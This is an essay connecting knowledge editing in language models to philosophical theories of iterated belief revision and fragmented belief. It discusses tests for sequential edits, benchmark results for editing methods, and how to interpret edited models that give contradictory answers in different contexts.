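Take the request prompt $x$ with its new answer $o^*$, and another question $z$ with a possible answer $y$. For a small step of size $\eta$ that raises the probability of $o^*$, the probability of $y$ changes approximately as follows:

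$$\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid z) \approx \log p_\theta(y \mid z) + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o^* \mid x)$$

Conditioning on a fact $p$ changes the credence in $q$ as follows:

$$\log P(q \mid p) = \log P(q) + \log \frac{P(p \mid q)}{P(p)}$$

Under conditioning on $p$, the change in the probability of $q$ depends on how much more likely $p$ would be if $q$ were true. Under a gradient step, it depends on how far the two answers rely on the same weights in the same direction. Two answers can share weights because their sentences look alike, even though neither fact is evidence for the other. A gradient step that makes "The Tower is in Rome" more probable might therefore do the same for "The Louvre is in Rome", while hardly changing the probability of "The Tower is in Italy".

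Training encourages a model to condition on text in its context, because the loss in next-word prediction is lowest when the model gives each word its correct probability given the words before it. If the context says that Coates went to San Salvador University, the model can predict her occupation better by using that fact. But nothing in ordinary training rewards the model for having weights that would change correctly when updated on a single new sentence.

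*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on single pieces of information often gives incoherent results. It adds a training stage that teaches the model to respond to one gradient step on a statement as it would to the same statement in its prompt. Igoe and colleagues used a different objective, scoring a model's stated probabilities against real outcomes. Its Brier score improved to as low as 0.177, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast. When they left one area of biology out of the training, the better calibration carried over to that area, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Training can therefore improve how a model handles probabilities without teaching it what depends on what.

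Self-training, like Gao and colleagues' method of training one copy of a model on another copy's answers, instead has the model draw conclusions with the new fact in its context, then uses gradient steps only to store those conclusions. The stored beliefs can then be only as good as the model's reasoning from context, which favors letting it reason at length before writing the training text. Weight edits can also damage that reasoning. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after a thousand edits a model was just as good at multiple-choice reasoning but much worse at judging when to believe a document, even on facts that nobody had edited.

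## Judging a sequence of edits

People who edit a deployed model usually make more than one edit. They might change the Eiffel Tower's location in March and its opening hours in June, then learn in July that the report behind the March edit was wrong. Anyone who tests the model in August has to know which of these edits should still hold.

### What AGM leaves open

AGM answers this only when the edits don't conflict. Write $p$ for the earlier edit and $q$ for the later one. If $q$ is consistent with what the agent believes after revising by $p$, the AGM postulates together give

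$$(K * p) * q = K * (p \wedge q)$$

so the agent ends up as if it had learned both at once. If a model has accepted that the Tower is in Rome and has no view on whether it is open, telling it that the Tower is closed must have the same effect as one request containing both claims.

Most edits contradict something the model believes, and AGM sets almost no limits on these. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, trace this to how an agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility. When the agent revises by $p$, the most plausible worlds in which $p$ is true move to the top of its new ranking. AGM doesn't specify the order of the remaining worlds, which the agent has to choose among when a later edit contradicts its beliefs.

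A belief set doesn't determine the missing order, since agents A and B had the same old beliefs but disagreed about the Tower's country after the Rome edit. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore proposed in 1997 that an agent revises an epistemic state $E$, which contains a belief set $B(E)$ and whatever else determines its response to new information. For most purposes, this extra part is the ranking.

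### Darwiche and Pearl's postulates

Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to AGM's. In the table, $E * p * q$ means revising by $p$ and then by $q$. The last column gives the equivalent condition on how the ranking changes when the agent revises by $p$.

| | Formal statement | In plain words | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If $q \vdash p$, then $B(E * p * q) = B(E * q)$ | A more specific report makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. | Worlds where $p$ is true keep their order among themselves. |
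| C2 | If $q \vdash \neg p$, then $B(E * p * q) = B(E * q)$ | A report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it. | Worlds where $p$ is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If $p \in B(E * q)$, then $p \in B(E * p * q)$ | If $q$ alone would lead the agent to believe $p$, learning $p$ first doesn't prevent this. | A $p$-world ahead of a not-$p$-world stays ahead. |
| C4 | If $\neg p \notin B(E * q)$, then $\neg p \notin B(E * p * q)$ | If $q$ alone would not lead the agent to reject $p$, learning $p$ first doesn't either. | A $p$-world level with a not-$p$-world doesn't fall behind it. |

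Under C1, a model that learns that the Tower is in Italy and then that it is in Rome should believe what it would have believed after learning only the second fact. C2 requires the same of a model that learns that the Tower is in Rome and then that it is in Milan. Under C3 and C4, learning a claim should not count against that claim.

The four postulates still permit strange behavior. Sauerwald and Beierle (2022), in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally*, prove that for every function a computer can calculate, some revision method that obeys the postulates calculates it through a series of revisions. Their construction needs only four possible worlds, because it stores its data in the numbers that rank them.

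### Two edits and four worlds

Four worlds are also enough to show how much the postulates leave open about ordinary edits. Let $P$ be "The Tower is in Paris" and $Q$ be "The Tower is open". The model believes both and ranks the worlds as in the top row of the table. An editor first tells the model that the Tower is not in Paris, then that the Tower is closed.

| | Most plausible | Next | Next | Least plausible |
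|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | Paris, open | Paris, closed | Elsewhere, open | Elsewhere, closed |
| After "not in Paris", by natural revision | Elsewhere, open | Paris, open | Paris, closed | Elsewhere, closed |
| After "not in Paris", by lexicographic revision | Elsewhere, open | Elsewhere, closed | Paris, open | Paris, closed |

Natural revision, also called minimal revision, promotes only the best worlds where the new sentence is true. When the editor adds that the Tower is closed, the best remaining candidate is "Paris, closed", so the model again believes that the Tower is in Paris. The second edit undoes the first, although the two don't conflict. Lexicographic revision, also called lexicographic upgrade, promotes every world where the new sentence is true. Its best candidate is "elsewhere, closed", which keeps both edits.

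Both methods satisfy all four postulates because none of the postulates applies to this pair of edits. "The Tower is closed" neither implies nor contradicts "The Tower is not in Paris", so C1 and C2 don't apply. If the model had received only the edit that the Tower is closed, it would still have placed the Tower in Paris, so C3 and C4 don't apply either. The same is true of most pairs of edits to unrelated facts.

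Natural revision gets worse with longer sequences. Suppose the model ranks worlds by how many of its original beliefs they make false, as Dalal's measure does. If an editor corrects 1,000 unrelated beliefs in turn, the top-ranked world consistent with each new correction is one where all the other original beliefs are true. The model therefore ends up believing only the last correction, whereas lexicographic revision keeps all 1,000.

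### Restrained revision

Booth and Meyer reject natural revision because of examples like the red bird, where the agent forgets Fred's color on learning that he isn't a bird. They add a postulate, which other researchers call Independence:

$$\text{If } \neg p \notin B(E * q), \text{ then } p \in B(E * p * q)$$

If learning $q$ alone would leave $p$ open, an agent that learns $p$ and then $q$ must still believe $p$. For example, an agent that learns that Fred is red and then that he is not a bird must still believe he is red, because learning that he is not a bird leaves his color open. Booth and Meyer's own method, restrained revision, makes the smallest change to the ranking that satisfies this postulate along with C1 and C2. It works like natural revision, except that it also breaks ties in favor of worlds where the new sentence is true.

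Restrained revision again places the Tower in Paris, because none of the four worlds are tied. It also loses 999 of the 1,000 corrections. Independence allows this because revising the original model with only the later correction would have made the earlier one false in it.

Booth and Meyer give an example against always using lexicographic revision. We see a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A local tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the two most recent reports, which together imply that the creature isn't red, so we'd have to stop believing what we saw. Restrained revision drops the local's rule instead. Darwiche and Pearl give an example that counts against restrained revision. We believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then get persuasive evidence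 against John, and then against Mary. Restrained revision concludes that only Mary did it, whereas Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both did.

The choice of standard depends on why the agent should believe the reports. If an editor has checked each request, later requests give no reason to doubt earlier ones that they don't contradict, so lexicographic revision is the better standard. But it gives too much weight to recent claims when a model reads claims of mixed quality.

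### The dispute over C2

C2 is the most disputed of the four postulates because it can discard information that the later edit doesn't contradict. Suppose an editor tells the model, "The Tower is in Rome and closed for repairs", and later, "The Tower is not in Rome." The later sentence contradicts the earlier one as a whole, so C2 requires the model to forget the repairs too.

Dropping both claims is sensible if they came from one unreliable report. But if the editor put two separately checked facts into one sentence, the model loses a fact for no reason. The editor can avoid this by requesting each fact separately, since lexicographic revision then keeps the one that was not contradicted. Booth and Meyer accept C2, and it is hard to object to for edits that each state one fact.

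Whether C2 is a reasonable requirement also depends on whether we read the edits as recording changes in the world. In *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) adapted the four postulates to belief update, where the world itself changes. They proved that C1 and C2 each conflict with Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, while C3 and C4 are compatible with them.

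C2 fails for update, as an example with two lamps shows. Both lamps are off. We hear that someone has changed them so that exactly one is on, and then that someone has changed them again so that they match. They may now both be on or both be off. Under C2, we would conclude that both are off, because we would have believed that if we had heard only the second report. That conclusion would be right if the first report had been a mistake. Similarly, if engineers moved the Tower to Rome and then back to Paris, the model should believe that the Tower was once in Rome, but it should not believe this if the Rome report was false.

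### Tests for an editor

For requests that correct errors, these principles suggest three tests, which compare copies of one model as the test for Extensionality does.

| Test | What the editor does | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A contradicted edit leaves no trace | Edits one copy with "Rome" and then "Milan", and another with "Milan" only | C2 |
| A compatible edit survives | Edits the Tower's city, then many unrelated facts, and asks for the city again | Lexicographic revision, but none of the four postulates |
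| Order matters only when edits conflict | Makes the same compatible edits in a different order in each copy | Lexicographic revision, but none of the four postulates |

A special case of the no-trace test is to edit a fact and then reverse the edit. If the model starts out believing that the Tower is in Paris, revising it by "Rome" and then "Paris" must give the same beliefs as revising it by "Paris" alone, which changes nothing. Every original belief should return, but *SAKE* cites experiments in which weight edits fail this test badly. The ranking need not return to its old order. Under lexicographic revision, a model edited to Rome and back may put the Tower in Rome if it later learns that the Tower isn't in Paris. A tester should therefore check what the model believes now, not what it would believe if Paris were ruled out.

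The survival test matches Recalcitrance, a stronger condition than Independence that requires an agent to keep $p$ after learning any $q$ that doesn't logically contradict it. The red creature is a counterexample to Recalcitrance as a general rule, so a tester should check that the later edits don't jointly conflict with the first. The tester should also account for the order of the edits. "The creature is red", "if it is red, it is a bird" and "it is not a bird" are compatible in pairs but not all together, and the last two learned override the first.

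Booth and Meyer also point out that two equivalent requests should have the same effect on the ranking as well as on the beliefs. They construct an agent that satisfies the original four postulates and has the same beliefs whether it learns $p$ or "not not-$p$", but its response to the next report depends on which one it learned. To test for this, an editor can run the Extensionality test but give both copies the same second edit before comparing them.

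Research on "lifelong" editing, in which one model receives many edits in turn, has mostly studied whether earlier edits survive later ones. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines sequential editing as a series of batches that share no requests, which doesn't require a later edit to contradict or reverse an earlier one. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) scores models on the edited facts, rewordings of the questions and unrelated facts. These scores cover survival and locality, but not the order of edits or contradicted edits. *AGM-Bench* tested contradicted information in prompts and found that models keep claims that a later step has retracted.

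### Evidence from long sequences

In an early study, Li and colleagues edited models such as the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 one fact at a time, then gave them general tests of knowledge and reasoning. With most methods the model kept its abilities for only a few dozen edits, and Knowledge Neurons severely damaged it in fewer than ten. PMET, another method that rewrites weights directly, did no visible harm after hundreds of edits. Larger models withstood ROME better than small ones. But after 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect.

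Jung and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The table shows percentages for edits from ZSRE, a question-answering dataset. The last column gives the edited models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Jung and colleagues don't state how many edits the models had received before the exam.

| Method | Edited fact | Reworded question | Unrelated fact unchanged | MMLU |
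|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.5 | 27.0 | 100 | 68.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.0 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 55.2 |
| ROME | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 26.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 23.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.4 | 57.3 | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| GRACE | 28.5 | 27.1 | 100 | 68.1 |
| LTE | 97.7 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 61.7 |
| LightEdit | 95.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 | 68.0 |

Jung and colleagues' own method, LightEdit, does not change the model's weights. It stores the edits as sentences in an external memory and retrieves the five that best match a question. A small classifier, trained on 1,000 examples, discards the irrelevant ones. If any remain, the model answers with them in its prompt, and the system lowers the probability of the first token of the model's old answer. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. LTE also retrieves edits, but it first fine-tunes the model to use them, and this fine-tuning probably explains its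 losses on unrelated facts and MMLU.

An external memory makes some of the tests easy to pass. Storing an unrelated fact doesn't disturb the entry for the Tower, the order of the entries needn't matter, and deleting an entry reverses the edit. But if the memory lists "Rome" and an editor adds "Milan", the retriever may return both unless someone removes "Rome". LightEdit's scores don't show whether it handles this case. It suppresses the original model's answer, "Paris", not the answer from an earlier edit.

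### Damage or irrational revision

A model that forgets an early edit might be following a bad revision policy, or its network might be broken. The table shows clear damage after ROME and MEMIT. The model scored near chance on MMLU, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 51.8 to almost zero. Revision postulates aren't useful for judging such a model, because it has lost both its old and new beliefs and the ability to express them.

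AlphaEdit's failure is easier to miss. It held 91.4 percent of the ZSRE edits, so it would score well on a test of efficacy alone, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly half and its TriviaQA score dropped to 4.0. No policy for revising facts about the world would make a model worse at answering exam questions in general. GRACE left the model's general abilities intact, but the edited model gave the new answers no more often than the unedited one did. On ZSRE, GRACE comes close to satisfying relative success because it changes almost nothing, but it is useless as an editor.

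The wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Under natural revision, a model that has lost the Rome edit answers "Paris" and otherwise works normally. A damaged model is more likely to answer with nonsense or with the object of another edit. All of these count as misses in an accuracy score.

The no-trace test needs a further control. A copy edited with "Rome" and then "Milan" has received two edits, while the copy edited with "Milan" has received one, so any difference between them could come from the extra edit's damage to the weights. The tester can give the second copy an unrelated edit before "Milan" and leave the unrelated fact out of the comparison. General exams such as MMLU cannot rule out damage, because they can miss the decline in a model's ability to judge documents that *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* reports.

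### Learning as iterated belief change

A sequence of edits is a sequence of training steps, so we can ask whether ordinary training already revises beliefs in an orderly way. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) proves a result of this kind for small networks whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. It treats each combination of inputs as a possible world. The network's belief set consists of the sentences that are true in every world for which the network outputs 1. Adjusting the weights may change some outputs, and therefore the belief set, so training produces a sequence of belief sets $K_1, K_2, \dots, K_n$.

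Aravanis had already shown that full meet revision followed by full meet contraction can reproduce every step of such a sequence. But full meet revision violates C2. Suppose an agent believes that the Tower is in Paris and open, and an editor tells it that the Tower is open but not in Paris. If the editor then tells it that the Tower is in Paris after all, an agent using full meet revision no longer has a view on whether the Tower is open.

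The 2025 theorem replaces these operations with lexicographic revision and its counterpart for giving up beliefs, moderate contraction. When an agent gives up a sentence $p$ by moderate contraction, it puts worlds where $p$ is false ahead of worlds where $p$ is true, except for the most plausible of the latter. The theorem states that one fixed pair of such operations can reproduce the whole sequence, with suitable sentences $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each step:

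$$K_{i+1} = (K_i * a_i) \div b_i$$

It assumes that, as training proceeds, the network's disagreements with any later stage only disappear and never return. This amounts to requiring that the output for each input changes at most once.

In one of Aravanis's examples, a network learns to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs are on. It starts by outputting 1 for all eight input combinations. Its belief set then becomes "at least one input is on", "the first or second is on" and finally "at least two are on". Each belief set implies the one before, so the network never gives up a belief, and expansion alone would have been enough. A second network, trained on 30 images to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, also satisfied the condition. Aravanis describes the condition as common in practice but not guaranteed.

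The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it constructs the sentences $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the network's behavior before and after each step. If the old and new belief sets contradict each other, $a_i$ states the entire new set. Almost any change would count as a revision if we could choose the new information afterward. In fact editing, the request is given first, and the question is whether the right beliefs follow from it. Language models also have no agreed list of possible worlds to fill the role that the network's inputs have in the theorem.

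Aravanis cites work by Schwind and co-authors that builds a classifier from improvement operators. These belief change operators make a new sentence more plausible by degrees, so one report may not be enough for the agent to believe it. The classifier performed competitively with standard methods on two-way classification. Improvement operators match fine-tuning more closely than AGM revision does, since an editor usually needs many gradient steps on the same sentence before the model accepts it.

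Aravanis's theorem does not cover reversed edits. Its main assumption rules out changing the same answer twice, which happens when an editor edits the Eiffel Tower's location in a model from Paris to Rome and then back.

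## Interpreting an edited model that contradicts itself

A language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may answer "Rome" when asked which city the Tower is in and "France" when asked which country. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a single logically closed set, and any such set that contains both answers and ordinary geography contains every sentence. But the model doesn't answer that the Tower is in Tokyo, and it answers most questions as sensibly as before. Describing its beliefs therefore requires a theory that allows them to be contradictory without implying that the model believes everything.

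### One agent, several bodies of belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. On Nassau Street, he would point north at right angles to the street. On the train, he would point north along the tracks. To get from one to the other, he would walk at right angles to the one he was leaving.

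Egan argues that recording all three beliefs in a single inconsistent set would misdescribe Lewis. Lewis acted on one sensible map of Princeton in some places and on a different sensible map in others. He didn't act as if the town had an impossible layout, and it's hard to say what that would involve. In Lewis's words, the body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer, and Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that it is more like an atlas.

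To make this precise, let $C$ be the set of contexts the agent can be in, and give each context $c$ its own belief set $K_c$, which is consistent and contains everything that follows from it. Then

$$\text{the agent believes } p \text{ in context } c \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p \in K_c$$

Each of these belief sets is a fragment, and several contexts can share one. The agent can combine premises only if they are in the same fragment. Suppose one fragment contains "The Tower is in Rome" and another contains "The Tower is in Paris". Together, these contradictory sentences would imply any claim, including that the Tower is in Tokyo, but no fragment contains both, so the agent never believes it.

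This restriction also applies when the premises are compatible. Egan describes a man whose television goes off in a power cut, so he goes upstairs to check his email on a computer that needs the same electricity. He knew enough to see that this wouldn't work, but he didn't use what he knew. Fragments therefore account for two failures of edited models, contradicting the new fact and overlooking its consequences.

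A description of a model that contradicts itself must include the contexts in which it gives each answer. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. Calling her uncertain is wrong, because an uncertain witness would hesitate. She does believe both things, but so does a witness who picks fat, beardless men out of lineups and describes a thin, bearded one to the artist. Elga and Rayo use an access table, which lists the information available to the agent in each type of situation. In Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each row holds a coherent set of credences, and the agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for its present situation.

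### The Tower in two fragments

Suppose an edited model uses the new fact when it completes encyclopedia entries and the old one when it plans trips. The table shows how each fragment would answer four questions.

| Question | Completing an encyclopedia entry | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Tower in? | Rome | Paris |
| Which country is the Tower in? | Italy | France |
| Which river is nearest to the Tower? | The Tiber | The Seine |
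| Which country is Rome in? | Italy | Italy |

The answers within each column are consistent. The answer about Rome is the same in both columns, just as Lewis's belief that the street and the tracks were parallel belonged to both of his fragments. A tester who asks for the city in an encyclopedia entry and for the country during trip planning gets "Rome" and "France", but these two answers alone don't show that there are two fragments. To show that, the tester has to ask all four questions in both contexts.

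The description predicts that the model's answers within one context will be consistent. The first three questions have two likely answers each, which gives eight combinations, and only two of them are consistent if the model also says that Rome is in Italy. If the model answers "Rome", "France" and "the Tiber" in one context, no single fragment can account for it. A tester could try dividing the context further, so that questions about countries select a different fragment from questions about cities. But if every question had its own fragment, the description would only list the model's answers, not predict them.

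### What the postulates require of fragments

The success postulate requires an agent to believe the new sentence, but a fragmented agent can believe it in some contexts and not in others. An efficacy test with one prompt shows only that some fragment contains the sentence. According to Elga and Rayo, Stalnaker assumed in *Inquiry* (1984) that a person believes something if at least one of their belief states includes it. By that standard, the edited model believes both that the Tower is in Rome and that it is in Paris. Elga and Rayo prefer to attribute a belief only when the access table predicts enough of the behavior people ordinarily expect of someone with that belief.

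An editor will usually want the edit to hold whenever the model is answering in earnest about the present world, which is more than either standard guarantees. A novel set in Paris, or a role-play as a tour guide from 1950, can keep the old location. The editor should list such exceptions before testing, because otherwise they could call any failure an exception afterward.

Locality has to hold in each fragment too. Suppose the edit also moved the Louvre to Rome, but only in the encyclopedia fragment. A tester who asked about the Louvre only while planning a trip would find nothing wrong, because the edit has no effect there. Gao and colleagues' ROME-edited model scored better on locality when it reasoned, but it also stopped using the edited facts when it reasoned. Testers should therefore ask about unrelated facts in a context where the model has just given the new answer.

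Each fragment is consistent by definition, so the remaining question is whether rationality requires the fragments to agree. Stalnaker thought that all of a person's actions could be rational if each was "guided by coherent conceptions of the way things are", even if no single conception guided them all. If that were all rationality required, contradictions between fragments would never count against an agent. Hofweber and colleagues' argument suggests that they can. If a model's beliefs aim at truth, a model that places the Tower in two cities fails to meet that aim in at least one context.

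Elga and Rayo take a middle position. In their theory, a rational agent must often think in ways that unify its fragments but needn't work out every consequence of what it believes. They arrive at it from a difficulty with single bodies of belief. An agent respects the step from $A_1$ to $A_2$ when its credence in $A_2$ is at least as high as its credence in $A_1$. If it respects every step in a chain, then

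$$cr(A_1) \leq cr(A_2) \leq \dots \leq cr(A_n)$$

so it also respects the leap from $A_1$ to $A_n$, which may be the conclusion of a long proof. With only one set of credences, nobody can require an agent to respect the obvious steps without also requiring it to see everything that follows from them. With several, we can require that when the agent's attention moves to a new sentence, the obvious consequences of that sentence become available next.

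If an edited model says that the Tower is in Rome and the user then asks which country the Tower is in, the model should at least answer "Italy". It is acceptable for the model to leave the Tower out of a list of iron structures in Italy, because nothing in that request brings up the edit.

When an agent merges two contradictory fragments, it has to give up one of the conflicting beliefs, and the norm of unity doesn't determine which. Merging could restore Paris everywhere, in which case the model would be consistent but the edit would have failed. Qwen3's return to its old beliefs when it reasoned may be a merger of this kind.

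Some apparent contradictions may not call for any merger. A historian may believe each claim in her book and also believe, knowing her own fallibility, that the book contains a mistake. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that no rational beliefs are inconsistent in this case.

### Evidence that context selects the answer

In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven or eight billion parameters on passages that each contained several new facts, then asked about the facts one at a time. The models recalled facts from later in a passage less accurately, with scores falling by up to 38.3 percent on a measure of similar meaning and up to 56.0 percent on a measure of shared wording.

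Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model learns each fact together with the text before it. To test this, they put that text back in front of the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer almost fully recovered. So the training had stored the fact, but the model could use it only in a context similar to the one where it had learned it.

They also proved a version of this for a simplified transformer that takes one gradient step on one sentence. They assumed that almost all the attention goes to two earlier tokens, one relevant to the new fact and one irrelevant. After the step, the model gives the new answer if both tokens appear, but an old answer if the irrelevant one is missing. Suppose an editor trains a model on a passage that describes the Tower's iron frame before saying that the Tower is in Rome. The model might then answer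 "Rome" after a sentence about iron and "Paris" otherwise.

This is close to Elga and Rayo's account, but it doesn't make the model's behavior reasonable. A person who uses different maps on the street and on the train is at least responding to different surroundings, whereas a sentence about the iron frame has no bearing on where the Tower is.

Simple remedies did not work well. Splitting the passage into separate sentences helped slightly with the later facts but hurt the early ones, perhaps because words like "it" were cut off from what they referred to. Training on paraphrases lowered recall throughout. Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, trains the model to make the same predictions from the last few tokens as from the whole passage. It reduced reliance on context by 45.2 percent and raised editing success by about a quarter over strong earlier methods.

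Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *EtCon* between what an edit stores and what the model writes. They edited an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and let it answer freely, with no correct words supplied along the way. It gave the new answer 16.6 percent of the time when edited by fine-tuning and 18.7 percent when edited with AlphaEdit. They then used reinforcement learning to reward whole answers that ended in the new fact, and the rates rose to 62.9 and 50.4 percent. The same training raised an unedited model's rate only from 2.8 to 5.2 percent, so most of the gain depended on the edit. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model sometimes produces by itself, and the edit may only have made the new answer common enough to reward. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the edited model already believed the fact in some hidden fragment.

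A model's answers can also change during one long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context with text, and asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered survey questions on politics. Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions, such as which tool to use, and had another model judge what position each action implied. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that shifted.

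| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Grok 4 took part only in the tasks without a debate, and it changed 27.2 percent of its answers after reading. Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their answers early in the conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on. Similarly, an edited model could keep the new fact in what it says about the Tower but not in the trips it books, or the reverse.

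These were questions of morals, safety and politics, on which a good argument may be a reason to change one's mind. A model that gives up a view after ten rounds of debate might therefore be revising a single body of belief rather than switching between fragments. A tester could tell the difference by filling the context with text on an unrelated subject. If the model then goes back to answering "Paris", only the context can explain the change, because the text gave the model no evidence.

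### Other readings of the same answers

A model that answers "Rome" in one place and "Paris" in another may have fragmented beliefs, but there are other ways to interpret it. These interpretations lead to different predictions, so a tester can compare them.

| Reading | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| The model has no belief about where the Tower is. | Even within one context, its answers don't predict its other answers, bets or plans. |
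| The model has one belief, held to a degree. | Repeated questions give the same mixture of "Rome" and "Paris" in every context, and the model hedges or accepts only cautious bets. |
| The model simulates several speakers. | The answer changes with the supposed speaker when the task and the question stay the same. |
| The model has several fragments. | Each context has a stable set of answers that fit together, whoever is supposed to be speaking. |

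Pooling trials from different contexts can hide the difference between a partial belief and a fragmented one. Suppose we test a model in 50 encyclopedia entries and 50 trip-planning conversations, and it answers "Rome" in 60 of the 100 trials. If it had a single credence near 0.6, we'd expect about 30 such answers in each context. If it instead gives 48 in one and 12 in the other, a credence of 0.6 describes neither context.

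The experiments by Smolin and Wilder suggest how to test whether an edited model lacks belief. Their equation predicts some of a model's responses from others through one hidden degree of belief. A tester could fit it to the edited model separately in each context. If it still predicted no better than chance, describing the model as having beliefs would serve no purpose. If it predicted well within each context but badly across them, that would favor the view that the model's beliefs are fragmented by context.

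Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities depends on the reasoning before them, based on 25 reports for each of 30 cases in every subject. They say the beliefs might belong to the weights, a single instance, or the model while it plays a particular persona, but they didn't test the last possibility. They also tried to predict a model's decisions from its probability reports, and its reports from its decisions. Evidence from a different piece of reasoning about the same case usually helped somewhat, but evidence from the same piece generally helped more, sometimes much more.

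An edited model's answer about the Tower's location might therefore depend partly on its weights and partly on the reasoning it happens to produce. To separate the two, a tester could sample 20 pieces of reasoning and ask several questions after each. If the answers after each piece agreed with one another, but some pieces led to Rome and others to Paris, the context that selects the fragment would include the model's own reasoning.

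Andreas's view that a language model simulates the people who wrote its training text is also partly a theory of fragments, in which the simulated speaker is the context. Nothing has gone wrong if an edited model gives the old answer because it is accurately imitating a tourist who hasn't heard the news, but the edit needs more work if the model gives that answer in its own voice because the question began with a different phrase.

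### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects that fragments can fit any behavior, since one can always invent another. His example is Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict as Lewis's did. According to fragmentation, Magellan will act on a belief when the fragment that contains it is active. But Norby can find no account of what makes a fragment active except that it is guiding behavior. The supposed law then reduces to the tautology that when you are disposed to act as if $p$ is true, you are disposed to act as if $p$ is true.

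Norby thinks psychology doesn't supply a better account. Whether a person recalls something depends on cues, and cues don't follow any fixed division of memory. Someone may fail to recall Oregon's capital but remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". He allows that researchers could discover which conditions bring out which beliefs, but he thinks those findings would be the whole explanation, with no need for fragments.

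He adds that a fragment is too weak to count as a belief. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In that conversation I act as if the tooth were gold, but I don't believe it. Similarly, a model that outputs "Rome" in only a few contexts may be acting as if a claim were true without believing it.

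Elga and Rayo reply that an access table describes what information an agent has available, not the agent's internal mechanisms, much as ordinary decision theory doesn't describe how a brain stores probabilities. They accept the danger of inventing too many fragments, and say the table should divide situations finely enough to capture most of the agent's rational behavior but coarsely enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Egan also wants limits on how finely a theorist may divide contexts, so that some possible behavior would count against attributing any beliefs at all.

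With language models, a tester can go further and fix the contexts before seeing any answers. Zhou and colleagues' contexts meet this condition, because the earlier text either precedes the question or is absent. Norby could still say that the presence of the text explains the answer and the fragment adds nothing. But the fragment adds something if related answers change together, so that when the earlier text brings back "Rome", it also brings back "Italy" and "the Tiber". If a tester asked three two-way questions in each of four fixed contexts, and the answers were independent and equally likely, the chance of a consistent set in all four would be $(2/8)^4$, or one in 256.

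Existing results on edited weights give the fragment theory mixed support. Slocum and colleagues' model both used and rejected its implanted law of gravity, but it drew consequences from the law in at least one context. After ROME's edits, Qwen3 usually gave the new fact when asked directly but almost never correctly answered the questions that depended on it. A fragment that contains the name of a new prime minister, but nothing that follows from it, is hardly a body of belief. Qwen3 might still draw the consequences once the new fact has come up, since Gao and colleagues' portability questions don't mention it. A tester could ask Qwen3 who the prime minister is and then, in the same conversation, ask who that person's wife is.
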